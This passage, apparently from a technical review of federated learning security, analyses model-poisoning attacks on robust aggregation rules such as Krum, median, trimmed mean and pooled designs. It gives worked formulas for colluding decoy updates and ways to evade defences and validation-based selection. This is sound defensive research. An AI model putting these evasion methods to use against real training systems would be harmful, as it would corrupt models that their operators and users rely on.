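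The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when a fifth of the clients were hostile. For attackers who didn't know the aggregation rule, it shows the loss from the strongest of three general attacks. The CIFAR10 rows are for a neural network called AlexNet. All the clients took part in every round (50 for CIFAR10, 80 for Purchase and 100 for digits), except on FEMNIST, where the server picked 60 of 3,400 each round.

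| Data and rule | Knows both | Rule only | Updates only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR10, MultiKrum | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR10, trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR10, median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| Purchase, trimmed-mean filter | 89.2 | 89.2 | 18.9 | 8.5 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, MultiKrum | 78.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
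| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 24.3 | 20.1 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST, median | 30.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

In the CIFAR10 rows, seeing the honest updates made little difference. An attacker who knew neither the aggregation rule nor the updates still did at least two thirds as much damage as one who knew both.

In a few rows, attackers who knew less did more damage. On FEMNIST, for example, the general attack damaged MultiKrum more than the attack tailored to it. More knowledge can't hurt an attacker, because one who knows the aggregation rule can still use the general attack. A fair comparison therefore lets each attacker use the best attack its knowledge allows.

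On that basis, the model lost another 2.1 points on average when an attacker who already knew the rule could also see the honest updates. This average covers seven rules on CIFAR10 (with two neural networks), Purchase and digits, where clients hold similar data. When the attacker couldn't see the updates, the model lost 9.2 points more if the attacker knew the rule than if it didn't.

Most of those 9.2 points come from one defence, the trimmed-mean filter in the table. If the average excludes that filter, the gain from knowing the rule is 3.0 points. The filter is a version of Fang and colleagues' validation test, which compares the model with and without each update. When the server uses a trimmed mean for this comparison, it discards an enormous update, so the update makes hardly any difference and scores about as well as an honest one. The filter lets some of these enormous updates through,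 and they ruin the model. An attacker that doesn't know about the filter keeps its updates small, so it doesn't find the flaw.

This is good evidence for assuming that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, even if the average gain is modest. Knowing the rule helps most when a defence has a specific flaw, and this defence would have looked fairly safe on Purchase if the attacker in the test had not known the rule.

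Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure averages only three runs. On Purchase under the trimmed mean, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 16.9 points when the attacker knew the honest updates and by 26.8 points when it didn't. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to randomness in training. Some results in their discussion also don't match their table. For example, under Krum on FEMNIST, the loss from an attacker who knows neither the honest updates nor the aggregation rule is 1.9 points in the discussion but 8.0 in the table.

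They also provide the comparison missing from Baruch and colleagues' paper. On the datasets with similar data, Little Is Enough did 1.1 points more damage on average when the attacker calculated the mean and standard deviation from the honest clients' updates rather than only from its own. In one case, under Krum with AlexNet, the attack did 8 points less damage.

Knowing the honest updates helped the attacker more when fewer clients took part. In another test on CIFAR10, the server processed ten of the 50 clients each round, so on average only two were hostile. Under Krum, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 34.0 points with the honest updates and 15.8 without them. The difference had been half a point when all 50 clients took part. Without the honest updates, the attacker may have had too few updates of its own in each round to make a good estimate.

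*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises these attacks for a different reason. The hostile clients act together within a round but plan each round separately, so they miss the gains from consistency between rounds. An attacker can plan across rounds without seeing any more honest updates, so the tests may understate what a partial-knowledge attacker could do.

### Knowing the number of clients

Wang and colleagues treat the number of honest clients as a separate item of knowledge. Their global-knowledge attacker knows the number and intercepts the honest clients' reports. Their partial-knowledge attacker knows only the number, and their local-knowledge attacker knows neither.

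A local-knowledge attacker trains its clients to make the model worse and hopes that the effect survives aggregation. An attacker who knows the number can aim for a particular result. Suppose n clients send models and f of them are hostile. The attacker trains normally on its own data to get an estimate E of the average honest model. To make the overall average equal X, each hostile client sends

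(nX − (n − f)E) / f

Suppose two of ten clients are hostile and the attacker estimates that the honest clients' updates average 1. To move the average of all ten to −5, each hostile client sends (−50 − 8)/2 = −29. This cancels the honest updates as in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma, but it uses an estimate of their total, so any error in the estimate carries over to the result.

One of the three systems that Wang and colleagues attack makes this scaling impossible. For each parameter, a client may send only one of two values,

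c + r(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) or c − r(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where c and r describe the range that the server has set. An honest client chooses between them at random, with odds that depend on its true value. With ε = 1, the two values are c + 2.16r and c − 2.16r. An honest client whose true value is at the top of the range, c + r, sends the higher one 73% of the time, so its reports average c + r. A hostile client that wants the parameter to rise sends the higher value every time, which gives it more than twice the influence of that honest client.

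If the server averages the reports, the attacker needs to know only which direction is harmful. Intercepting reports can help it find that direction, but can't help it choose a more damaging number, because it has only two numbers to choose from.

### When clients' data differ

Baruch and colleagues' method relies on the hostile clients' data being typical. Suppose half the honest clients serve one type of customer and send updates around 1, while the other half send updates around 3. If all the hostile clients belong to the first group, the attacker will estimate the mean as 1 instead of 2 and underestimate the spread. Controlling more clients of the same type won't correct this error, though each extra client would make the estimate more accurate if all clients had similar data.

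FEMNIST is the only dataset in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main tests with a natural division between clients, since each client has one person's handwriting. Each attacker again used the best attack its knowledge allowed. Seeing the honest updates let attackers lower the model's accuracy by another 5.6 points on average on FEMNIST, compared with 2.1 on the other datasets. The drop in accuracy on FEMNIST grew from 8 points to 30 under Krum, and from 20 to 30 under the median. Krum adopts a single update, so an attacker who can see all of them can adjust its own until Krum selects it.

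Little Is Enough shows the same pattern. Its advantage from using the honest clients' updates was 4.5 points on FEMNIST, compared with 1.1 on the other datasets. Under Bulyan, it did 32.0 points of damage with those updates and 20.5 without them.

Dissimilar client data also make hostile updates harder to spot, so they don't make a system safer. Fang and colleagues found that the error rate rose as they made clients' data less alike, except under Krum, where it fluctuated. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that damage also grew as data became less alike, even when attackers couldn't see honest updates. On FEMNIST under MultiKrum, an attacker who knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates cut accuracy by 79.5 points, from 86.6% to about 7%.

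An operator whose clients hold very different data therefore has more reason to test against an attacker who sees the honest updates, especially if the server uses Krum. But hiding those updates may not be enough to protect the model.

### Corruption before and after the sample is drawn

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) studies a more general form of the question by comparing two adversaries that can corrupt a limited fraction of some data. The oblivious adversary alters the source of the data before sampling, while the adaptive adversary alters the sample after seeing it. An omniscient attacker resembles the adaptive adversary, except that it must choose which clients to control before it sees the updates.

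Collecting more data than the algorithm needs can weaken an adaptive adversary. The user collects m items, the adversary corrupts some of them, and the user then runs the algorithm on n of the m items, picked at random. In the earlier Krum example, two hostile clients placed their value just below the lowest of five honest updates. If the server collected updates from 70 clients and gave Krum a random seven, the attacker couldn't know which honest update would be the lowest of those seven.

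Blanc and Valiant proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) that the two adversaries are equivalent up to a polynomial factor in the sample size. If an algorithm solves a statistical task with n items against an oblivious adversary, it can also solve the task against the corresponding adaptive one by taking a larger sample, of size polynomial in n, and running on a random subsample of it.

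For a system with millions of phones, this suggests that seeing honest updates need not help an attacker much, provided the server collects many more updates than it uses and makes its random choice after they arrive. But the number it must collect could be a polynomial that grows quickly. If the larger sample had to contain n² updates, a rule that works with 20 would need 400, and with n³ it would need 8,000. A group of 20 banks has only 20 clients, too few to supply either sample.

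The theorem also concerns samples from a common source, so it doesn't directly cover clients with dissimilar data, the case where attackers in the experiments gained most from seeing honest updates. And it doesn't imply that Krum or the median, applied to a fixed set of updates, works equally well against both adversaries.

Taking a random subsample without collecting more updates can help the attacker. Suppose four of the 20 banks are hostile. They are always in the minority if the server uses all 20 updates, but if it uses a random five, they are a majority of those sampled in about 3% of rounds.

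## Collusion, and coalitions confined to a subgroup

Hostile clients that pool their data can estimate the honest updates better than any of them could alone. Communicating also lets them take different roles in one attack, which sometimes helps them far more than a better estimate does.

### A decoy and its partner

The simple rule that Blanchard and colleagues rejected in favour of Krum adopts the submitted update U with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. If V̄ is the mean of all n submitted updates, that sum is

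Σ ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n ‖U − V̄‖² + Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the server in effect picks the update nearest to V̄.

A lone hostile client can't gain much from this. If it sends an update at a distance D from the honest clients' mean, V̄ moves only D/n toward that update, which is still (n − 1)D/n from V̄. The server will pick it only if D is at most n/(n − 2) times the distance from the honest mean to the nearest honest update. With ten clients, that factor is 1.25, so a hostile update must be almost as close to the honest mean as the nearest honest one to be picked.

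With two hostile clients there is no such limit. If the honest updates sum to S and the attackers want the server to adopt p, one of them sends p and the other sends the decoy

(n − 1)p − S

which puts V̄ exactly at p. In the earlier example, eight honest clients sent 1, the partner sent −10 and the decoy was −98. To make the server adopt −1,000, the decoy would have to be −9,008.

The pair hardly needs to know S. With the partner at −10, V̄ only has to be closer to −10 than to 1, which any decoy below −43 achieves. For example, a decoy of −1,000 moves V̄ to −100.2, which is 90.2 from the partner, 101.2 from the honest updates and 899.8 from the decoy.

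The two clients do need to agree on which of them sends −98 and which sends −10. If both send −98, V̄ is −18.8, and if both send −10, V̄ is −1.2. In either case the server picks an honest update.

They could do this without exchanging messages during training, for instance if each client tossed a coin to choose its part. Two clients would then fill both parts in half of all rounds. With five hostile clients among 20, both parts would be filled in 94% of rounds, and the server would adopt −10 in each of them.

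Full knowledge can also replace communication. If every hostile client sees all the honest updates, knows its accomplices and runs the same program, each can work out the same plan, including which client acts as the decoy (say, the lowest-numbered one). Permission to collaborate therefore adds little to full knowledge in Blanchard and colleagues' threat model. Attackers with partial knowledge gain more from communicating, because each sees different data.

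### Mutual support under Krum

Against Krum, hostile clients do better to send identical updates than to use a decoy. Suppose, for example, that a model has very many parameters and that honest updates lie at a distance of 1 from their true mean and √2 from one another. With ten clients and f = 3, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the five nearest others, so an honest update scores about 5 × 2 = 10.

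Suppose c colluders know the true mean and all send it with a harmful shift of length a. Each has c − 1 neighbours at distance zero and needs 6 − c honest ones, at a squared distance of 1 + a². Its score is

(6 − c)(1 + a²)

and the server adopts it if this is below 10.

| Colluders among ten clients | Largest shift the server will adopt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
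| 5 | No limit |

With five colluders, each honest update has only four honest neighbours, so its score must include a hostile update as the fifth. It therefore always scores worse than the colluders' updates.

Four colluders who estimate the mean from their own clean updates can still achieve a shift of about 1.9. But suppose the four don't communicate, and each adds the shift to its own clean update. Their updates are now √2 apart, and the squared distance to an honest update is 2 + a². Each scores

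3 × 2 + 2 × (2 + a²) = 10 + 2a²

which is worse than an honest score for any shift. Real updates vary more than this, so some hostile ones would get through, but in this example communication matters far more than exact knowledge of the honest mean.

Agreement helps attackers against the median too. In an earlier example, five honest clients had a true gradient of 0.05 and four hostile ones had to guess its sign. If the four pool their clean gradients, they all push in the harmful direction 69% of the time. If each guesses alone, all four guess correctly 13% of the time, and 35% of the time they split two against two and their pushes cancel out.

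### Attackers that never communicate

*XFED* proposes an attack of the same name for hostile clients that neither communicate with each other nor know the aggregation rule. They may share a goal and whatever code the malware carried when it infected them. After infection, each client uses only its own data and the global models it receives.

In each round, a hostile client trains normally to get a local model b. It then sends

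b − μ · b/‖b‖

which moves b a distance μ toward zero. (Another version uses only the signs of the parameters.)

To choose μ, the client records how each parameter has changed from one global model to the next. It takes the median of those changes and their median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance from that median. For each parameter it calculates

s = median + λ × MAD

with λ = 4 in the main tests, and μ is the length of the vector of all these values. If a parameter has changed by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, for instance, the median is 2, the MAD is 1 and s is 6. The single large change has little influence. The idea is that the steps between global models reflect how much honest clients' models differ, so a shift of similar size should look like ordinary variation.

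The server helps these attackers coordinate by giving every client the same starting model, w. In the paper's formulas, b is the client's whole model, not its change from w. If w has length 10 and each client's training adds a change of length 1 in an unrelated direction, two clients' models have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The hostile clients therefore all push in nearly the same direction without exchanging messages.

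The method is better suited to a bank that takes part in every round than to a phone. In a test meant to represent phones, the server picked 500 of 50,000 clients per round. At that rate, a given client would receive two successive global models only about once in 10,000 pairs of successive rounds, yet under the threat model every attacker has the whole sequence.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when 20% of clients were hostile, averaged over the last tenth of training. It compares XFED's unit-vector version with the most damaging of four colluding attacks: Min-Max, its close relative Min-Sum, Little Is Enough, and the attack of Fang and colleagues. The colluders could use the updates of all compromised clients, and the last attack also used knowledge of the aggregation rule. SignGuard is a newer filter for hostile updates. FLTrust compares each update with one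 the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

| Data and rule | XFED | Best colluding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Digits, median | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Digits, MultiKrum | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Digits, SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 |
| Digits, FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR10, mean | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR10, median | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR10, trimmed mean | 51.2 | 52.4 |
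| CIFAR10, MultiKrum | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR10, SignGuard | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR10, FLTrust | 8.8 | 8.7 |

XFED beats existing attacks by substantial margins against several newer defences, including SignGuard, but not against the classic rules. The paper's claim of such margins in almost all cases is therefore too broad. Under the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum, each tested on all eight combinations of data and model, the best colluding attack did more damage than XFED in 15 of 24 cases.

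Two of those eight combinations have identical losses, to two decimal places, for Min-Max and Little Is Enough under all three rules, although their accuracies without an attack differ. At least one set of losses is probably a copying error. Excluding both combinations, the colluders lead in 10 of 18 cases.

Because these tests compare different attacks, not the same attack with and without communication, they don't measure what communication adds. Colluding clients could also run XFED, so its large lead under SignGuard probably comes from the direction and size of its shift, not from any advantage in working alone. The results do show that attackers can do severe damage without communicating. On digits, 5% of clients were enough to break five of the newer defences. The paper uses such results to dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that the plain mean is sufficient in production, though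 the smallest share of hostile clients it tests, 1%, is a hundred times the share they estimate for model poisoning.

*XFED* argues that collusion is impractical because firewalls may notice the traffic, phones connect and disconnect unpredictably, and the attack may fail if someone takes over the server that directs it. But Joker, one of the paper's own examples of silent malware, sends stolen data out of infected phones, so it already has a way to communicate.

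*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack coordinated by a server called an orchestrator. The hostile clients never contact one another. Each sends its update to the orchestrator, which knows the aggregation rule, simulates the real server and adjusts the updates to avoid detection. The orchestrator can't see honest clients' updates, so it uses the hostile clients' clean updates in their place.

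Shaaban and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy on digits from 92.62% to 9.22% against MUD-HoG, a defence that looks for hostile clients in the history of their gradients. That drop doesn't show how much the orchestrator contributed, since the same clients might have done much of the damage separately. Shaaban and colleagues also describe Krum and the trimmed mean as designed for attackers who don't collude. They are wrong about Krum, because Blanchard and colleagues explicitly allowed hostile workers to collaborate.

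### Pools that compete

Some systems limit a coalition's reach by combining updates in separate groups. García-Márquez and colleagues propose one such system, Resilient Federated Chain, which has no central server. It divides the clients into pools, each run by a coordinator called a miner. In every round, each miner takes the current global model from a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. The miner sends the model to its clients and combines their updates into a candidate model. The network then scores all the candidates on a public validation set and adds the best one to the blockchain as the global model for the next round.

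An older design, Proof of Federated Learning, used the plain mean in each pool and chose the candidate with the highest accuracy. García-Márquez and colleagues let the operator choose both the aggregation rule and the score. Because pools don't communicate during training, a hostile client can directly affect only its own pool's candidate.

Each model trained for 100 rounds. In one set of tests, hostile clients in either one pool or every pool flipped their labels. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR10 when the network selected the candidate with the lowest validation loss.

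| Rule | No attack | One pool attacked | Every pool attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no pools | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean in pools | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Krum, no pools | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Krum in pools | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With mean aggregation, pools gave complete protection against an attack confined to one pool, because the network could choose a candidate from another. When every pool had a hostile client, no good candidate was left and accuracy fell to 0.16.

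Krum prevented this collapse equally well with and without pools, so these results are not evidence that pools make Krum more robust. Krum also lowered accuracy by 12 points when nobody attacked. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Krum did a little better with pools than without under the attack on every pool (0.88 against 0.84), but also when there was no attack (0.88 against 0.86).

The damage varied between datasets. With the mean in pools and every pool under attack, final accuracy was 0.51 on photographs of faces, 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.94 on digits. Accuracy in the last round is also an unreliable measure. García-Márquez and colleagues point out that the two attack scenarios are equivalent without pools, yet the plain mean ended at 0.11 on digits in one and 0.98 in the other.

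The paper's white-box attackers can collude within a pool, but the experiments did not use their full powers. The experiments tested only label-flipping and a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and neither attack was designed against the aggregation rule in use.

García-Márquez and colleagues describe strengthening such attacks by scaling up the update, as in model replacement, but scaling backfires against Krum. In the earlier example with nine honest updates between −1 and 3, a hostile update of −1 would score 23, compared with 8 for the update Krum selects. Multiplying the hostile update by ten, the number of clients, gives −10 and raises its score to 788.

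GeoMed, one of the rules they test, is especially vulnerable to collusion. As the paper defines it, GeoMed adopts the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, whereas the usual geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances. Squaring the distances lets a decoy get its partner's update selected. In the decoy example, the partner's −10 has a sum of squares of 8,712 and an honest update has 9,922, so GeoMed selects the partner's update. With plain distances, the sums are 176 for the partner and 110 for an honest update, so the partner's update is not selected.

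In pools, GeoMed kept its accuracy of 0.84 on CIFAR10 when every pool contained label-flippers. This doesn't show that it resists colluders, because the paper guarantees only "at least one" hostile client in each attacked pool, and a decoy needs a second hostile client to work with. The paper also doesn't state how many pools or hostile clients there were. It does guarantee that at least one pool meets the requirements of its aggregation rule, so the network still had a sound candidate to choose when every pool was attacked.

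Selection by validation is less reliable against backdoors, because ordinary validation images don't reveal them. García-Márquez and colleagues planted a backdoor in one pool in a CIFAR10 experiment that used the mean to aggregate updates within each pool. Accuracy on the attacker's task reached 0.94 during training and ended at 0.70, so the network had probably selected the poisoned candidate at least once.

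García-Márquez and colleagues conclude from the high loss on the attacker's task that the backdoor failed under the robust rules, even where accuracy on that task was also high. They explain the combination as correct answers given with low confidence, which an operator could block with a confidence threshold. The numbers don't fit that explanation. With Krum in pools and every pool under attack, accuracy on the attacker's task for digits was 0.78 and the loss was 12.06. When a model's top choice among ten classes is correct, that class has a probability of at least 0.1, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at most 2.3. The high average must come from the other 22% of images, where the model gave a high probability to a different answer. A confidence threshold might therefore block few of the 78% that were correct.

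### Ten pools of ten

Suppose 100 clients are divided into ten pools of ten, and every pool uses Krum. Blanchard and colleagues' condition, 2f + 2 < n, allows three attackers in a pool of ten and 48 in a single group of 100. Four attackers can therefore exceed the limit in one pool, and 40 can exceed it in all ten, but it would take 49 to exceed the limit in a single group.

Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but doesn't by itself give the attackers complete control. In the idealised calculation above, four colluders in a pool of ten could shift the result by at most 2, and it took five to shift it by any amount. At five per pool, controlling every pool takes 50 attackers, the same number needed to control a single group of 100 under the same assumptions.

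These totals assume that the attackers can spread themselves evenly. If 20 attackers land in pools at random, the probability that a given pool gets four or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.11, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. On average, 1.1 pools exceed the limit, and at least one does in about 79% of draws. Twenty attackers can never exceed it in more than five pools, so at least half the candidates come from pools within the limit.

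If validation reliably picks a sound candidate, the attackers must exceed the limit in all ten pools to succeed, so random placement makes pools safer than a single group. With 49 hostile clients, a single group is always over its limit, but all ten pools are over theirs in only about one in 15 random draws.

A coalition that can choose its pools removes this advantage. Twenty attackers could then exceed the limit in five pools instead of about one. Forty attackers assigned at random would land exactly four to a pool about once in 80,000 draws, but if they can choose their pools, they can do it every time. The operator therefore needs to assign clients to pools at random and prevent them from moving or rejoining to get the pool they want.

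Attackers may need only one pool to plant a backdoor. If validation can't distinguish a backdoored candidate from a clean one, the network chooses between pools almost at random. With 20 randomly placed attackers, it would select a pool over its limit in about 11% of rounds. If the attackers chose their pools, that would rise to 50%.

García-Márquez and colleagues assume that attackers collude only within a pool. This restriction barely weakens the attackers at the aggregation step, because an update in one pool can't change the Krum scores in another. But attackers who colluded across pools could estimate the honest mean more accurately by combining clean updates from 20 clients instead of four.

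Colluding attackers could also interfere with the selection. Suppose they control one pool, and its backdoored candidate has a validation accuracy of 0.83. The candidates from the other nine pools score 0.84, so the network rejects the backdoored one. But if accomplices in the other pools send slightly harmful updates that Krum still accepts, and these lower the other candidates to 0.82, the network selects the backdoored model. The accomplices don't have to exceed the limit in their own pools, but they have to know which pool's candidate they are helping.

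## Whether tests that claim the worst case carry it out

García-Márquez and colleagues assumed attackers with white-box knowledge but tested attacks that need very little of it. Other papers do the same. An experiment shows only how a rule fared against the attacks tested, not whether it withstands every attack covered by the threat model.

### Lower and upper bounds on harm

As before, let H(A, s) be the expected harm when the server uses rule A and the attacker uses strategy s, and let W(A, S) be the greatest harm over a class S of strategies. Suppose a tester runs attacks s₁, …, sₖ from that class, and a theorist proves that no strategy in it can do more harm than B. Together they have established that

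max H(A, sᵢ) ≤ W(A, S) ≤ B

If three attacks lower accuracy by 1, 3 and 4 points and a proof limits the loss to 30, the worst case is between 4 and 30 points. A fourth attack narrows this range only if it lowers accuracy by more than 4 points. If it lowers accuracy by 20, the lower bound rises to 20. Failed attacks cannot reduce the upper bound, however many are tried. Without a proof, the only upper bound is the complete loss of the model.

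This makes it risky to rank rules by their test results. If one rule loses 4 points and another loses 9, the attacks may simply have been better suited to breaking the second. New rules have an advantage in such comparisons because researchers have had years to design attacks against older ones such as Krum and the trimmed mean.

The lower bound is itself an estimate because H is an average over random training runs. Ergisi and colleagues report that a strengthened version of Krum averaged 26.2% accuracy on FEMNIST under one attack, with a standard deviation of 31.7 points over three runs. Those figures are consistent with two runs that collapsed to about 4% and one that reached about 71%.

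### The omniscient attack that Krum survived

Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an attack they called omniscient, in which hostile workers sent the opposite of the true gradient, greatly scaled up. Krum withstood it. *Fall of Empires* explains that Krum succeeded because the updates were so large, since only small reversed updates get past it. The attacker had all the knowledge it needed to defeat Krum, but the test had it send updates that were too large.

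Yin and colleagues' tests of the median had a different weakness. Their attacker changed each label y to 9 − y and then trained as usual. According to *Fall of Empires*, the resulting gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones, so they did little to move the median.

*Fall of Empires* tested both rules again on CIFAR10 with 25 workers and averaged ten runs. The attacks began only after the model had made some progress. All the hostile workers sent −ε times the average honest gradient. The paper used 12 hostile workers against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule allows among 25.

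With the median, training failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. It stalled at ε = 0, when the hostile workers sent only zeros, and succeeded at ε = −10, when they exaggerated the honest gradient. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10, the setting most like the original test.

Krum has a proof, so how could this happen? The proof requires that

cσ < ‖g‖

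where g is the true gradient, σ measures the noise in honest gradients and c is a constant. Because gradients shrink during training while the noise remains, this condition eventually fails. If c = 3 and σ = 0.1, for example, it holds when the gradient has a length of 2 but not when the length is 0.2. From then on the proof promises nothing.

A small example shows Krum failing in this way. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three hostile workers each send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Each hostile update scores 0.0244 and the best honest one 0.0304, so the server adopts −0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction. The number of hostile workers is within Krum's limit, but the honest gradients have a standard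 deviation of about 0.2, almost as large as their mean.

*Fall of Empires* does not dispute the earlier theorems. It argues that keeping the output within a fixed distance of g is not enough, and proposes that a rule's average output F should satisfy

⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0

This is weaker than the first condition in Blanchard and colleagues' definition, which already required the output to point in roughly the right direction. But Krum's proof establishes that condition only when the noise is small compared with the gradient.

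The experiments measured accuracy and loss, not σ or ‖g‖, so they don't confirm that the noise condition was what failed. The attack's theorem didn't apply, because it requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which comes to 884 for ε = 0.1, 52 for ε = 0.5 and 20 for ε = 1. The experiment had 14, and the attack worked at all three settings. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for Krum to fail, but not necessary.

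### A bound lost in the implementation

A proof can also fail to cover the version of a rule that people run. For rules that treat each parameter separately, the possible error grows with the size of the model. If an attacker can shift every parameter by e, the whole update moves by e√d, where d is the number of parameters. Stronger rules look for the direction in which the submitted updates vary most and remove or downweight the updates responsible. In theory, their output A then satisfies

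‖A − μ‖ ≤ Cσ√(f/n)

Here μ is the true mean of the honest updates, σ is their largest standard deviation in any single direction, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on d, the number of model parameters.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that practical versions lose this property. Finding the direction of greatest variation is too expensive for a full-sized neural network, so implementations cut each update into blocks and apply the rule to each block separately. The guarantee then holds only within a block. If there are m blocks and the attacker reaches the limit in all of them, the total error is

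√m · Cσ√(f/n)

With a million parameters in blocks of 1,000, that is about 32 times the original bound. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this gap. They report that it almost completely destroyed the models' performance, while earlier attacks with the same aim had little effect. Anyone who ran only the earlier attacks would have concluded that the implementation was as robust as the theory promised.

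### Easy datasets and simple attacks

In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. They also retested one method, FedRecover, which repairs a model after the server has identified the hostile clients. It worked well on the handwritten digits and pictures of clothing used in the original paper, but poorly on FEMNIST and CIFAR10.

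Their later paper, *Decoding FL Defenses*, reports a survey of 50 papers. About 30% used only MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and about 40% used simplistic attacks. Digits are so easy to learn that a model can lose much of its honest training signal and still classify them well. An easy dataset therefore lowers the measured harm of every attack, including strong ones, and a better threat model does not correct this.

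### Four recent defences

Papers on new aggregation rules now usually include some attacks that use the honest updates, but less often include one designed against the new rule. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack designed against its own rule, and is useful to compare with three defences from 2025 and 2026.

| Paper | Stated knowledge | Attacks in the tests | Any designed against the new rule? |
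|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues (2024) | All clients' data and the global model | Six existing attacks and one new one | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues (2025) | The rule and all clients' updates, but not the server's synthetic updates | Twelve, including two described as adaptive | No |
| Ergisi and colleagues (2025) | The rule and the honest updates, with collusion | Little Is Enough, the *Fall of Empires* attack, label-flipping and sign-flipping | No, but they tuned the strength of the first two |
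| Shome and Eiers (2026) | Possibly the global model, with coordination; the rule and honest updates are not mentioned | Little Is Enough, the *Fall of Empires* attack, Min-Max, Min-Sum, Sine and PoisonedFL | One, with a single adjustable strength |

**Synthetic updates.** Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that adds copies of one submitted update before taking a median or trimmed mean. They tested a wider range of attacks than the other three papers did, and error rates on digits stayed between 5% and 7% with a fifth of clients hostile. They call two of the attacks adaptive, but neither, as they describe it, takes the synthetic copies into account. One makes small changes to honest updates, and the other tunes the scaling of a backdoored update. For both, they cite *A Little Is Enough*, which is six years older than the defence.

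The server's copies are the obvious target for an attacker. In the earlier example with one parameter, a decoy got its partner's update copied. By default there are 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and the server adds 50 copies. If all 50 were copies of a hostile update, the attacker would have 70 of the 150 values. If all 70 were below the honest values, the median would fall between the fifth and sixth lowest of the 80 honest ones. Without any copies, it would fall between the 30th and 31st, much closer to the middle, so the defence would have made the attack stronger.

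With 26 hostile clients, the attacker would have 76 of the 150 values and could set the median to any value. Yet Fang and colleagues report error rates of at most 12% with 45 hostile clients. The attacks in that test must have either rarely won the selection or made poor use of it.

Another of their tests suggests that hostile clients can get their own update selected. When the server applied the selected update alone, without a median or trimmed mean, the error rate rose from 8% to 91% under two of the attacks. An attack designed to get its update selected and still influence the result after the median is taken would be a much harder test of the full defence.

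The convergence proof assumes the synthetic updates are clean, so it puts the hostile share at 20/150, or 13%, when it could be 47%. It also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which neural networks don't have. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their good results on neural networks. But those results only give lower bounds on the possible harm, so they can't replace a proof.

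**Penalties for similarity.** Ergisi and colleagues say they use the strongest adversarial model, and two of their attacks do use the honest clients' mean. They tried several strengths for each and kept the one that moved the server's result furthest from the honest average. This is better than using a fixed strength.

In both attacks, however, all f hostile clients send the same vector, and this rule gives that vector no weight. The search could therefore do little more than change the relative weights the server gave the honest clients.

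Sign-flipping, in which each hostile client reverses its own gradient, hurt the rule most and needed no knowledge of other clients. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST with 20 clients, six of them hostile, when clients smoothed their gradients over successive rounds.

| Attack | New rule | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Little Is Enough | 82.7% | 12.7% |
| *Fall of Empires*, small ε | 82.6% | 83.8% |
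| *Fall of Empires*, large ε | 83.5% | 3.8% |
| Label-flipping | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Sign-flipping | 68.4% | 81.0% |

An omniscient attacker can also flip signs, so the strongest attacker reduces accuracy by at least 19 points here, not the five points lost to the informed attacks. The new rule's worst result is still far better than the other rule's. Ergisi and colleagues leave both the best colluding attack and theoretical guarantees to future work, so nobody yet knows how far below 68.4% the accuracy could fall.

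In Shome and Eiers's compression-footprint defence, the server compresses each update with some loss of detail and records five numbers about the result, such as the error introduced and the reduction in size. The server then takes a median that gives less weight to clients whose numbers are far from the majority's. With 9 of 25 clients hostile, this defence gave the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 points of the best in the rest.

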